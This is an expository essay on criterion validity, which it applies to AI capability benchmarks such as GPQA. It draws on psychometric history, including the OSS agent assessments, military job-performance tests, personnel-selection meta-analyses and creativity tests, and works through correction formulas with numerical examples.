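# Criterion validity of AI capability evaluations for skills that are hard to define

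## What criterion validity is, and what it requires

Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores agree with, or predict, an outcome outside the test, called the criterion. Psychologists developed the idea for choosing employees, soldiers and students, but it applies equally to artificial intelligence. A typical question there is what evidence would show that a model that scores well on a test of research ability can do research.

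Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, put a version of that question to an audience soon after Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had offered a score of 87% on GPQA as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. GPQA is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. It has 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel asked whether such a score means that Claude can write a research paper, and whether it means that Claude can help with high-school homework. These are very different claims to base on the same score.

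To settle the first claim, someone would have to give several models the test, have the same models do research, judge that research, and check whether the models with higher scores did better work. More multiple-choice questions would not settle the claim. Most of the difficulty is in judging the research.

### The basic terms

In a routine criterion validity study, the investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion on the same subjects, and computes a correlation (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*). The correlation coefficient, r, is 0 when the two sets of numbers have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together in a straight line.

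If the investigator measures the criterion at about the same time as the test, the study concerns concurrent validity. Cronbach and Meehl's example is a multiple-choice spelling test that a school wants to use in place of dictation. If the criterion comes later, the study concerns predictive validity. They cite a vocational-interest test by the psychologist Edward Strong. College students who scored high on engineering interests were mostly in engineering careers 19 years later. The test does not have to resemble the criterion in either kind of study. An employer who does not care whether workers can manipulate blocks may still use a block test if the scores predict something that does matter. Likewise, a test that closely resembles research may not predict anything about research performance.

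Incremental validity is how much a test adds to prediction beyond the measures already available. Suppose one test correlates 0.50 with later job performance and a second correlates 0.40. If the two tests correlate 0.60 with each other, their best weighted combination correlates about 0.52 with performance, so the second test adds almost nothing. If the two tests are uncorrelated, the combination reaches 0.64. Employers choose second measures on this basis. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) estimated the validity of a general mental ability test at 0.65 when combined with an integrity test, and at 0.63 when combined with either a work sample or a structured interview. Likewise, a new AI benchmark is useful for prediction only if it predicts something that older benchmarks, or simply the model's release date, do not.

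Reliability is how consistently a test or criterion gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement. Following classical test theory, Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, defines it as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between people rather than measurement error. If two reviewers grade the same twenty papers and their grades barely agree, a single reviewer's grade is an unreliable criterion. Reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, a word count of each paper would be the same every time but would reveal little about the paper's quality.

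A criterion can also be wrong in ways that repeating the measurement does not reveal. Criterion deficiency means that the criterion leaves out part of what matters. The number of papers a scientist publishes, for example, leaves out whether the results were correct. Criterion contamination means that something other than the skill influences the criterion. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions. The rating may reflect the score as much as the decisions, and the test will appear to predict performance partly because the score influenced the rating.

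Both faults occur in studies of AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes outcome measures that cover only the part of performance that the AI system makes easier, and others that give higher scores to fluent or long-winded text even when the skill has not improved.

### What error and selection do to a correlation

Random error in either measurement pulls the observed correlation towards zero. Psychometricians call this attenuation, and the formula for it goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904:

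observed r = true r × √(test reliability × criterion reliability)

If a test's true correlation with the criterion is 0.60, and the reliability is 0.8 for the test and 0.5 for the criterion, the observed correlation will be about 0.38. This is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.63. Even a perfect true correlation would be observed as only about 0.63.

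An investigator who knows the reliabilities can use the formula to correct the observed correlation. Dividing 0.38 by 0.63 corrects for error in both the test and the criterion, and recovers the 0.60. But anyone who uses the test has to use it with its errors, so it is more practical to correct only for error in the criterion, by dividing 0.38 by √0.5, which gives about 0.54. Gottfredson adds that, with large samples, an employer would pick the same tests using an unreliable criterion as using a reliable one, provided that both criteria measure the same kind of performance. The estimated weights would only be smaller.

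AI evaluators rarely have large samples. A psychologist may test hundreds of recruits, whereas a study of AI models may have only ten models to compare. An observed correlation of 0.38 across ten cases has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.33 to 0.81, which is compatible with both a useless test and an excellent one. The correction for attenuation does not reduce this uncertainty or correct for contamination. If all the reviewers favour papers from famous laboratories, they will agree with one another, so reliability will look high and the formula will not reveal the bias.

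Selection distorts the correlation in a different way. An employer hires mainly people who scored well and so has performance records only for them. Among people whose scores are all similar, the scores cannot explain much. Psychologists correct for this with a formula known as Thorndike's Case 2, after Robert L. Thorndike:

corrected r = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation among the people who were hired, and u is the standard deviation of test scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If r is 0.30 and the standard deviation among those hired is half that of all applicants, u is 2. The numerator is 0.60, the denominator is √1.27, or about 1.13, and the corrected correlation is about 0.53.

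The correction assumes that the employer selected on the test score itself, that the relation is a straight line, and that the scatter around the line is the same at every score. It also assumes that "all applicants" is a definite group, which is true for a job but much less clear for AI models. The leading models of a given month tend to have similar benchmark scores, so restriction of range is a real problem, but the wider population could include last year's models or every model since 2020. If the choice of population doubled u from 2 to 4, the corrected correlation would rise from 0.53 to 0.78 with no new data.

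### Choosing the criterion

In *Personnel Selection* (1949), Thorndike divided criteria into three levels. The ultimate criterion is the complete final goal for which an organisation selects or trains people. An immediate criterion is available soon after the test, and an intermediate one comes later and is closer to the final goal. For a military pilot, the immediate criterion might be passing flight school, the intermediate one an instructor's assessment in an operational unit, and the ultimate one the pilot's whole contribution in war. Bechtoldt (1951) pointed out that an intermediate criterion can also serve as a predictor for a later stage.

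In practice, nobody measures the ultimate criterion. The textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* treats it as a hypothetical construct, and this applies even to ordinary jobs. The chapter's partial list of what the criterion includes for an administrative assistant ranges from typing speed and filing to initiative and relations with clients, and each item must be defined before anyone can measure it.

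For research, the scheme's criteria might be a reviewer's score this month, then publication and use by other researchers over some years, and finally a lasting contribution to knowledge. The last is often a retrospective criterion, an outcome that people can identify as a success only after the fact. Waiting for a later criterion also gives funding, fashion and luck more time to affect the result.

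For decades, personnel psychologists validated selection tests against an immediate criterion, grades in training. Gottfredson recounts that criticism of this practice grew after Edwin Ghiselli compiled data in 1966 showing that tests predict training results and job performance to different degrees. For some goals, such as performance in combat, which is Gottfredson's example, a substitute criterion is still unavoidable. Justifying the substitute requires arguing first that the measure captures the kind of performance it names, and second that this kind of performance serves the organisation's goal, and a correlation between the test and the substitute does not support either claim.

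Gottfredson adds that there is generally no "ultimate" standard for checking the criterion, as the criterion is used to check the test. Criterion scores can also change with their purpose, because supervisors rate differently when pay and promotion depend on the ratings. She cites a finding by C. J. Bartlett that when an organisation collected the same performance measure twice, once for research and once for appraising staff, the two sets of scores were sometimes uncorrelated.

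### When no criterion is good enough

Cronbach and Meehl argued in 1955 that validating a test against a criterion means accepting the criterion as an adequate definition of what one wants to measure. An investigator who does not accept it can check it against a better criterion, but that one may need checking too, and so on without end. Their paper describes an alternative for such cases, called construct validation. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety or mathematical reasoning, that people postulate to explain performance. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that attribute.

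Their example of a weak criterion is a psychiatrist's rating of "compulsive rigidity". A psychologist hopes to predict this rating from whether patients count the dots in a drawing test. One patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sample of rigidity as straightening blotters. If several tests and the psychiatrist's rating all correlate, we can conclude that they share some common factor, but calling one of them "the criterion" gives it no special authority.

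Construct validation tests a network of predictions instead of making a single comparison with a criterion. If a test measures anxiety, scores should rise under certain threats, differ between certain groups of patients, agree with other measures of anxiety, and be unrelated to social class. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations a nomological network. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the design of the experiment, so an investigator who always blames the theory can keep defending a bad test. Cronbach and Meehl therefore required new data after every change to the theory.

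People can come to trust a test more than the criterion they first judged it against. They first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with how hot things felt, then found that thermometers gave more regular results. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a teacher complained that a high-scoring child was stupid, psychologists would look for an explanation of the complaint. Trusting a test over its criterion is legitimate but easy to abuse. Thermometers had support from evidence that did not depend on touch, such as the constant melting points of samples of the same material.

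Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, went further and argued that validity has no separate kinds. In his unified view, summarised in 1995, validity concerns the inferences and decisions people base on a score, and a correlation with a criterion is one of several pieces of evidence for them. This changes evaluation practice less than it might seem to. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), which applies Messick's theory to automatic scores for machine-written text, still recommends checking concurrent validity where a validated reference criterion exists and construct validity where none does.

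Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) made a more basic objection in *The Concept of Validity*. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlation is not part of this definition. Larger AI models with more training tend to do better at almost everything, so a vocabulary quiz might correlate well with research output across models even if research ability had no effect on quiz scores. The quiz would then have criterion validity, but by this definition it would not be a valid measure of research ability.

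Whether the causal objection matters depends on the use. For someone who only wants a forecast, the quiz is good enough as long as the correlation lasts. But developers can train a model on quiz-like material, which would raise its quiz score without improving its research. Cronbach and Meehl described the same problem with human pupils: if coaching improves the test score but not the schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. AI developers can coach far more thoroughly than any tutor, so the objection probably matters more in practice for models than for job applicants. Evaluators still need criteria, because they have to find out whether "research ability" is a single attribute that affects scores, and results from actual research are the most direct evidence.

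*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas in a framework for AI evaluation. The framework starts from the claim someone wants to make. If the claim is about what the test measured, such as accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, the evaluator mainly has to show that the questions cover the subject and that the result holds in other settings. If the claim is about a different measurable outcome, criterion validity is the most important requirement. If it is about an abstract ability such as reasoning, the evaluator needs construct validity above all, and a nomological network, which AI research mostly lacks.

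Salaudeen and colleagues applied the framework to GPQA, using only the evidence in the paper that introduced it. They found no evidence of predictive validity for the claim that a model can answer scientific questions in general, because the paper had not compared accuracy with any later performance. They credited the benchmark with some concurrent validity because of human experts' accuracy. That seems generous, since the experts were answering the same questions, and their accuracy is not an outcome outside the test. Salaudeen and colleagues gave this credit partly because they call anything directly measurable a criterion, including the score on another benchmark. Their proposed remedies, which include comparing scores with real graduate examinations and following a system's later performance across scientific fields, come closer to a criterion in the older sense.

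*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies on construct, content and external validity, which it takes from a 2025 framework, but it leaves out criterion validity, which the framework also includes.

### Why hard-to-define skills strain the method

A spelling test is fair if it uses a fair sample of words from a dictionary, which lists everything the test could ask. Nobody has such a list for open-ended research or invention, where part of the skill is finding a problem that nobody has listed, so test designers choose tasks they can score. The people who build the criterion face the same pressure and may well leave out the same things, such as the choice of problem. The test and the criterion would then agree closely because both omit the same part of the skill.

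Successes are also rare, which limits how high the correlation can be, even for a perfect test. Suppose that one project in a hundred succeeds, that test scores follow a normal distribution, and that the top 1% of scorers are exactly the ones who succeed. The ordinary correlation between score and success is then only about 0.27. If half the projects succeeded and the test were still perfect, it would be about 0.80. Other statistics handle rare events better, but none can make up for having only three successes to study. Where luck decides much of who succeeds, the criterion is also unreliable, which lowers the correlation further.

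Cronbach and Meehl's numerical example, which concerns creativity, shows roughly how much precision to expect. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variance in the creativity test is unrelated to creativity. Suppose also that the creativity test correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, which suggests that at least 36% of the variance is relevant. The share that reflects creativity is then between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl called even the 36% tentative, because the test and the puzzle might overlap in something other than creativity.

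The criterion may also deserve less trust than the test. A benchmark applies the same rule to every answer, while a judgment of research quality may depend on the reviewer. Universities faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. *The criterion problem* (1980) reviewed many kinds of indicators of success in graduate education and stressed the faults that make it hard to draw conclusions about how selection relates to performance.

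An earlier example of this complaint appears in Bingham and Freyd's (1926) manual *Procedures in employment psychology*, which mentions an investigation involving executives that had to stop for lack of a sound criterion. Bingham and Freyd preferred measures of output when output depends mainly on the worker, and called supervisors' ratings the least dependable criterion. For professional work they also accepted signs of standing such as an entry in "American Men of Science", which reflects reputation as well as ability. Executives and scientists produce little that can be counted like factory parts, so investigators often have only ratings and reputation to use.

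## Selecting wartime agents and soldiers

Psychologists who tested recruits for the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American intelligence and sabotage agency of the Second World War, also had to rely mostly on ratings. From late 1943 to 1945 they studied 5,391 recruits and then tried to find out how well those who went overseas had done their jobs. In *Assessment of Men* (1948), the OSS Assessment Staff concluded that much of the disagreement between their predictions and the later results came from faults in the criterion.

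### Testing people for jobs nobody could describe

The main centre, Station S, was a country estate in Virginia. Candidates came in groups of about eighteen and stayed for three days. Before they arrived, they gave up their names and exchanged their clothes for army fatigues, so that nobody could tell a colonel from a sergeant. Each candidate invented a cover story with a false birthplace, education, occupation and home, and staff tried to trap candidates into dropping it. Station W, in Washington, ran a one-day version, mainly for people who would work at rear bases.

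Alongside written tests and interviews, the staff used situational tests, in which assessors watch how candidates handle a practical problem. They borrowed from British officer selection the idea of giving a problem to a group with no appointed leader. In a demonstration for a Chinese general near Kunming, for example, groups of ten officers had to build a bridge over a stream 15 feet wide. Each officer also had five minutes to direct a squad through a staged emergency.

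At Station S, two assessors wrote a personality sketch of each candidate. The staff argued over the sketch in a meeting and agreed on ratings from 0 to 5 for traits such as motivation, intelligence and emotional stability. From the 45th class on, they also rated each candidate's fitness for the proposed job.

The assessors often had little idea what a candidate's job would involve. The candidate's information sheet usually named the job in a single term, such as "cartographer" or "team member". Many of the operations were still being planned, and others took place behind enemy lines with no witnesses. Few of the Washington officials who briefed the assessors had worked in the field. The OSS Assessment Staff admitted that in the early months they based their picture of the agents partly on spy novels and films. Many recruits were also given a different job when they arrived overseas, so even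 a correct prediction could be about the wrong job.

### Four weak criteria

The staff collected four kinds of judgment, called appraisals, on how people had performed. They obtained at least one acceptable appraisal for about 1,190 of the 2,748 assessed people who went overseas. The table gives the correlation between the job rating at each station and each appraisal, with the number of people in brackets.

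| Appraisal | Where the judgment came from | Station S | Station W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas staff | Assessors travelled to the war zones and interviewed superiors and colleagues | 0.37 (88) | 0.53 (83) |
| Returnee | Colleagues described the person after coming home, and assessors turned the descriptions into ratings | 0.19 (93) | 0.21 (173) |
| Theatre commander | Assessors rated the written comments of the person's superior | 0.23 (64) | 0.15 (158) |
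| Reassignment area | Assessors interviewed the person on return, with the superior's report in hand | 0.08 (53) | 0.30 (178) |

Four of these figures, including the 0.53, are already corrected for the sample's restricted range. The appraisals also agreed only moderately with one another, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.59. One of the higher values, 0.58, was between the two methods that both drew on the superior's report.

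Each method had its own bias. Superiors put about three-quarters of their trait ratings in the top two of five categories, and one superior gave the top mark 90% of the time. A senior officer who reviewed another commander's glowing reports asked "why didn't they get more done in the field?" For the returnee appraisal, the staff tried to prevent this leniency by telling informants to spread their ratings along a normal curve. Anyone who did so would have put a quarter of their colleagues in the lowest group, even in a unit where everyone did well. Informants also understood the traits differently from the assessors. Some officers rated a capable enlisted man as unintelligent only because he was not a leader.

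Working conditions also affected the later ratings. The OSS Assessment Staff describe two men who both left Station S with a Low Average rating for emotional stability. One did office work in London and later received a High Average rating, because nothing had put him under strain. The other fought behind enemy lines in Malaya, showed signs of breaking down, and received the lowest grade. The assessors may have been right about both men. Another agent, whom they call Guy, passed with a High Average rating and did well in France. The Gestapo then captured and tortured him, which no test could have predicted, and he ended the war as a psychiatric casualty.

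The staff considered the overseas interviews their best criterion. They had thought so before they computed any correlations, but they admitted that the higher correlations made them trust the method even more, which is circular reasoning. The interviewers were also assessors, so they might have looked for the same qualities abroad as at home. But they rarely knew whose prediction they were checking, because candidates had used false names at the stations and the ratings stayed in Washington.

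The staff were surprised that three days of assessment predicted no better than one. The difference between 0.37 and 0.53 could be due to chance in samples of this size, and the two stations assessed different people. At Station S, 43% of cases were to operate behind enemy lines, compared with 15% at Station W. The staff thought that a more precise picture of the candidate was useless without an equally precise picture of the job. The results for separate traits fit this explanation fairly well. In the returnee appraisals, Station S ratings of intelligence correlated 0.53 with colleagues' ratings of intelligence, but the correlations were 0.11 for leadership, 0.03 for emotional stability and 0.00 for social relations, the three traits that the three-day stay in the country was mainly meant to reveal.

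A closer reading of 36 cases gave a similar result. Judges compared the original sketches with colleagues' later reports and found the description of the person essentially correct in 30 cases, but the forecast of performance correct in only 24. The reports in these cases were unusually clear, so the success rate is probably too high for the programme as a whole. Some of the worst errors involved four energetic, sociable men whose self-interest the assessors had underestimated or excused. One later faced a court martial for looting.

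Nobody could say whether the programme had done any good overall, because the OSS had no usable records of how often people failed before assessment began and sent overseas very few of the roughly 25% whom the assessors turned down. The staff recognised from the outset that they would "never know certainly whether we had been an asset or a liability". Medical records offer a little evidence in the programme's favour. The OSS had 52 psychiatric breakdowns among about 20,000 people. At that rate, about six of the 2,372 people assessed at Station S would have had breakdowns, but only two did. Of the 3,071 assessed at Station W, seven did, close to the expected eight.

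One small study used a narrower criterion, skill at observing and reporting enemy forces. Officers in one branch listed twelve agents who were very good at this and sixteen who were very bad. Among those the staff had assessed, the good observers averaged 3.3 on the relevant tests and the bad ones 2.5. The staff calculated that chance would produce such a difference fewer than two times in a thousand. But they treated 171 test results from fewer than twenty people as separate observations, so the evidence is weaker than they calculated. The bad observers did better on both memory tests, which someone looking only at the overall average would have missed.

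The staff advised their successors to devise and test the appraisal system before choosing any tests, because the appraisal defines what the tests should aim at.

### Building a criterion for military jobs

In the 1980s the US armed services followed this order more closely. They already had the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), a set of ten written tests of subjects such as arithmetic, vocabulary and electronics, but they lacked a criterion they trusted. Through their Job Performance Measurement project, they built hands-on tests in which soldiers, sailors and airmen carried out tasks from their own jobs while examiners scored them. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) reviews the results.

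The services had previously validated the ASVAB against grades in training. These were easy to obtain and reasonably reliable, but they came mostly from written tests, so they could leave out skill with equipment and depend more on verbal ability than the job did. Since ASVAB scores also depend on verbal ability, the shared format could make the test look more valid than it was. Supervisors' ratings were flawed because supervisors tend to form one general impression of a person, partly from personal liking, and repeat it on every line of the form.

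For Marine riflemen, the hands-on test covered twelve basic areas of infantry duty, including land navigation, first aid, communications and grenades. The project weighted the tasks by how important job experts judged them to be. The twelve areas made up 60% of the total score, live-fire rifle shooting made up 25%, and advanced versions of two of the basic tasks made up the remaining 15%.

A hands-on test can closely resemble the job and still give unreliable scores. When Marines repeated the tasks, the reliability of their scores ranged from 0.73 for land navigation down to 0.17 for the advanced task with the squad automatic weapon. The basic task with the same weapon had a reliability of 0.20. For some of these tasks, a single attempt poorly predicted how the same Marine would do next time.

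Aptitude also predicted some tasks much better than others. Scores on the ASVAB's General Technical composite, which the Marine Corps used to assign recruits to infantry jobs, correlated 0.51 with land navigation, 0.13 with live rifle fire and 0.02 with hand grenades. Correcting for the unreliability of each task gives about 0.60, 0.19 and 0.04, so measurement error does not explain the differences. The ASVAB's validity for riflemen therefore depended heavily on the experts' weights, and shifting weight from shooting to navigation would have raised it. The National Research Council insisted that the services had to justify the hands-on score as a measure of the job before using it as a benchmark, but it did not propose different weights.

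The project also compared the hands-on tests with cheaper measures of performance:

| Measure | Correlation with hands-on score |
|---|---|
| Air Force interviews in which people explained how they would do a task | 0.54 to 0.81 |
| Written tests of job knowledge | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Written tests of what Army training courses had taught | 0.14 to 0.58 |
| Ratings by supervisors, colleagues or the people themselves | 0.09 to 0.45 |

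The figure was 0.81 for air traffic controllers, perhaps because explaining a decision is close to what they do at work. It was 0.54 for jet engine mechanics, who may be able to describe a repair without being able to make it.

How far a written test can replace the hands-on test depends partly on how much statistical correction one accepts in the correlation between them. John Hunter, a psychologist who worked on test validity, had estimated the correlation between job knowledge and work samples at up to 0.80, after correcting for unreliability and range restriction. The National Research Council warned that such corrections depend on strong assumptions. In its own example, of Navy machinist's mates in the engine room, correcting for unreliability alone raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.55. Even the corrected value leaves much of the variation in hands-on performance unexplained. But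 a written test might still be good enough if it led the services to choose the same aptitude tests and the same recruits as the hands-on test would.

The ratings could still be useful despite their low figures. Army researchers found that they reflected effort, leadership, personal discipline, fitness and military bearing, none of which the hands-on tests measured. A soldier might perform every task correctly for an examiner and be careless or disruptive for the rest of the year. The tests also omitted tasks too dangerous, slow or expensive to stage, which is one reason the Air Force added its interviews. An army that used only the hands-on score as its criterion would tend to choose aptitude tests that predict technical skill and ignore those that predict whether a soldier is reliable.

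### The dispute over general validity figures

Small differences between validity figures can have large practical effects. The National Research Council gives a made-up example in which a test correlates 0.40 with performance. Of the 100 people with low scores, 47 perform unacceptably, compared with 2 of the 100 with high scores. An employer would therefore want to know whether a test's validity is usually nearer 0.5 or 0.3, and psychologists have pooled hundreds of studies to find out.

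Schmidt and Hunter estimated in 1998 that tests of general cognitive ability had a validity of 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), by Paul Sackett and colleagues, gives an estimate of 0.31, below the 0.42 for structured interviews.

Most of the gap comes from the correction for range restriction. The higher figure is based on the assumption that the standard deviation of scores among workers was only 0.67 times that among applicants. Reversing that correction with Thorndike's formula lowers 0.51 to about 0.37, which is roughly 70% of the way to 0.31. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the data. For example, Schmidt and Hunter's figure is for jobs of medium complexity.

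Sackett and colleagues objected that most of the pooled studies were concurrent, meaning that investigators had tested people who already held the job. Employers had usually chosen these people by some other method, which narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that it correlates with the test. If an employer hired people based on interviews, and interview ratings had little to do with test scores, the employees' scores would vary almost as much as the applicants'. Applying a large correction to every study would then exaggerate the test's validity.

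In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that range restriction in concurrent studies can be substantial and that investigators should keep correcting for it. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran also rejected the premise that current employees are a nearly unrestricted group. Sackett and colleagues defended their position in a further reply the same year. The missing evidence is the spread of scores among the people who applied for each job, which few of the older studies recorded. Without it, not correcting seems more cautious, but it makes 0.31 a low estimate.

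Better data on applicants would settle only part of the question, because both estimates are based largely on supervisors' ratings. In the military project, supervisors' ratings never correlated above 0.37 with hands-on performance. An employer cannot learn what those ratings measured or left out by correcting for range restriction. That requires building and validating the criterion as carefully as the test.

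## Creativity tests, grant scores and achievements recognised later

Anyone who wants to validate a test of creativity or scientific promise has to use a retrospective criterion, which means waiting for people to decide which work was important. They can't list the tasks in advance and test whether people can do them, as the armed services could with Marine riflemen, because nobody knows what will be discovered in the next twenty years.

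### Delay, selection and redefinition

The most obvious difficulty is that recognition can come decades late. In 1901 the statistician Karl Pearson published a paper on fitting lines and planes to scattered points, now associated with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data with many variables. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched the citation histories of 22 million papers for late recognition and dated the surge in citations of Pearson's paper to 2002. A psychologist who had tested scientists of Pearson's generation and counted their citations fifty years later would have treated the paper as a minor work. Investigators can avoid the wait by backdating a test, as some tests of AI foresight do. They give forecasters only what was known at some past date and check their answers against later events.

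Selection is another problem, because people remember the successes and forget the failures. A validation study that starts from famous successes and looks back at their early signs cannot show how many failures had the same signs. Almost all neglected papers stay neglected, for example, but famous exceptions can make neglect look like a sign of promise. One exception is the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete, whose citations took off only in 1994. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) counts 989,205 physics papers that had no citations in their first five years. Only 52 of them, about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two. The count misses papers whose citations rose later, and looser definitions give higher rates. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance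 at about one in a thousand for medical papers with few or no early citations.

Redefinition occurs when a work changes the standard by which people judge it. In 1955 Eugene Garfield proposed an index that would link scientific papers through their citations. The idea led to the Web of Science, the database Ke and colleagues used to count citations, including those to Garfield's own paper. His paper drew few citations for almost fifty years, then became popular around 2000. After that, "impact factor", a measure of a journal's citations, became the most noticeable new phrase in the titles of papers that cited his. A reviewer in 1955 could have assessed the paper as a proposal about indexing, but not as a contribution to a debate about research evaluation that hardly existed yet. Waiting longer does not solve this, because early and late reviewers apply different standards.

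### Scoring divergent thinking

Most creativity tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. The best known are the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which the psychologist E. Paul Torrance based on a theory by Joy Guilford. A typical item asks for unusual uses of a common object. Examiners traditionally scored the answers in four ways:

- Fluency is the number of relevant answers.
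- Flexibility is the number of different categories they fall into.
- Originality is how rare the answers are among other people who took the test.
- Elaboration is the amount of detail.

Suppose someone suggests using a brick to build a wall, build a barbecue, prop open a door or make red pigment. They score four for fluency and, if both building projects fall into one category, three for flexibility. The pigment answer earns points for originality if few other people thought of it. Originality therefore depends on the sample, since an answer that is unique among 30 pupils will probably not be unique among 3,000. It also depends on fluency. If each answer has a 10% chance of being rare, a person who gives 20 answers will have two rare ones on average, and a person who gives five will have 0.5. Some researchers have argued that fluency dominates the other scores so completely that those scores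 can be ignored.

Torrance advised against adding the scores together because each had its own meaning, but schools often use a single total to select gifted pupils. He also found a correlation of only 0.06 between the test's verbal and figural (drawing) forms. John Baer, a psychologist at Rider University, concluded in a debate published as *How Divergent Thinking Tests Mislead Us* (2011) that two forms with so little correlation cannot both measure general creativity.

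### Following pupils for fifty years

Most of the evidence that the tests predict anything comes from pupils at two elementary schools and a high school in Minneapolis, whom Torrance tested in the late 1950s. He and later researchers asked them as adults to list their creative achievements and aspirations. In 1999, Jonathan Plucker reanalysed the data and found that verbal scores strongly predicted adult achievement but figural scores did not. He suggested that the achievement checklists might favour people who are good with words.

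Fifty years after the original tests, researchers separated personal achievement from public achievement. Test scores correlated moderately with personal achievement but not with public achievement. Intelligence and creativity scores combined did predict public achievement, as did three traits from another of Torrance's instruments: love of work, tolerance of mistakes and being in a "minority of one". Men had more public achievements than women, but there was no difference in personal achievements. These people left school around 1960, so the gap in public achievement may reflect the careers open to women more than any difference in creativity. If so, opportunity contaminated public achievement as a criterion, though it is otherwise closer than personal achievement to what most people mean by invention or discovery.

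Baer objected that the test and the criterion were too similar. The test gives higher scores to people who give an examiner many answers, and the follow-up asked them to list their accomplishments. A talkative person could do well on both without having created much. Self-reports may also be inaccurate. When Baer and two colleagues asked fourth-graders how creative they were at several tasks, the children's answers did not match experts' ratings of what they made. Adults may know themselves better, and people are less likely to be wrong about having a patent or a published novel than about having a talent for drawing. But nobody can tell from the lists alone whether the test predicts creative achievement or whether both measures reflect the same habit of making lists.

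Studies of other groups have found modest correlations. A meta-analysis by Kyung Hee Kim, who defended the Torrance tests in the debate with Baer, found that creative achievement had a correlation of 0.22 with divergent thinking and 0.17 with IQ. If divergent thinking scores and achievement both followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.22 would mean that someone in the top half on the test had about a 57% chance of being in the top half on achievement. A more recent analysis of 117 correlations from 30 studies found a correlation of 0.16 between intelligence and creative achievement, with higher values for scientific achievement than for the arts.

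A creativity test could still be worth giving if it improved predictions made from IQ. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, another meta-analysis, found a correlation of about 0.25 between the two. Combined with Kim's two figures, this gives a multiple correlation with achievement of about 0.25 for both tests together, compared with 0.17 for IQ alone. The creativity test therefore has small incremental validity, and the two tests together leave about 94% of the variation in achievement unexplained. The calculation is rough because the correlations come from different sets of people.

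These averages also mix quite different kinds of study. *Divergent Thinking and Creative Achievement*, by Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues, includes both Torrance's 1969 follow-up of 46 gifted pupils after seven years and a 1971 study of 61 second-graders, which used a checklist of creative activities completed at the same time as the test. The second study is about concurrent validity, and a seven-year-old's activities in art class are a weak substitute for later achievement. Adults often complete the Creative Achievement Questionnaire, which covers ten fields. Researchers can add up the scores for all the fields or take the highest level a person reached in any one of them. A scientist with one great discovery could score below a versatile amateur by the first method but far above by the second.

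### Asking experts to judge the work

The psychologist Teresa Amabile developed a criterion based on expert judgement instead of self-reports. In her consensual assessment technique, participants all make the same kind of thing, such as a poem or a collage. Experts in that field then independently rate how creative each piece is compared with the others. The investigator does not give them a definition of creativity or train them to agree. If their ratings agree well, the average serves as the measure. The technique relies on the idea that poets can recognise a creative poem even if nobody can write down what makes it creative.

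Baer had experts rate poems, stories, mathematical word problems and equations by fifty eighth-grade pupils. The experts agreed well with each other, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the pupils' scores on one of Torrance's "unusual uses" items. The correlations were 0.08 for poems, 0.34 for stories, 0.19 for word problems and 0.09 for equations. Han gave 109 people two divergent-thinking tests and found no relation between their scores and their performance in three fields.

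Baer admitted that his study was small and had a different purpose. With fifty pupils, the 95% confidence interval for the poem correlation runs from about −0.20 to 0.35, which includes Kim's 0.22. A single item is also less reliable than a full test, which would lower the correlations. The results make it unlikely that the tests strongly predict creative work in general, but they do not show that the tests are worthless.

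Consensual assessment lets a study finish in weeks instead of decades, but for the same reason it cannot detect value that experts will recognise only later. The experts may also agree because they share tastes, and they could consistently give low ratings to a work that will overturn those tastes. Baer adds that people's creativity in one field barely predicts their creativity in another, with correlations near zero. If that is right, a rating of someone's poems could not replace a rating of their chemistry.

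### Patents, publications and rare success

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth used more objective outcomes. Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, began it in 1971 by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A test for their own age would not have told them apart, because most would have got nearly every question right. In one analysis, researchers followed 2,409 participants from the top 1% of ability for more than 25 years. Participants with higher total scores tended to have more creative accomplishments, and the balance between their mathematics and verbal scores helped predict the kind of accomplishment, such as a patent or a published novel.

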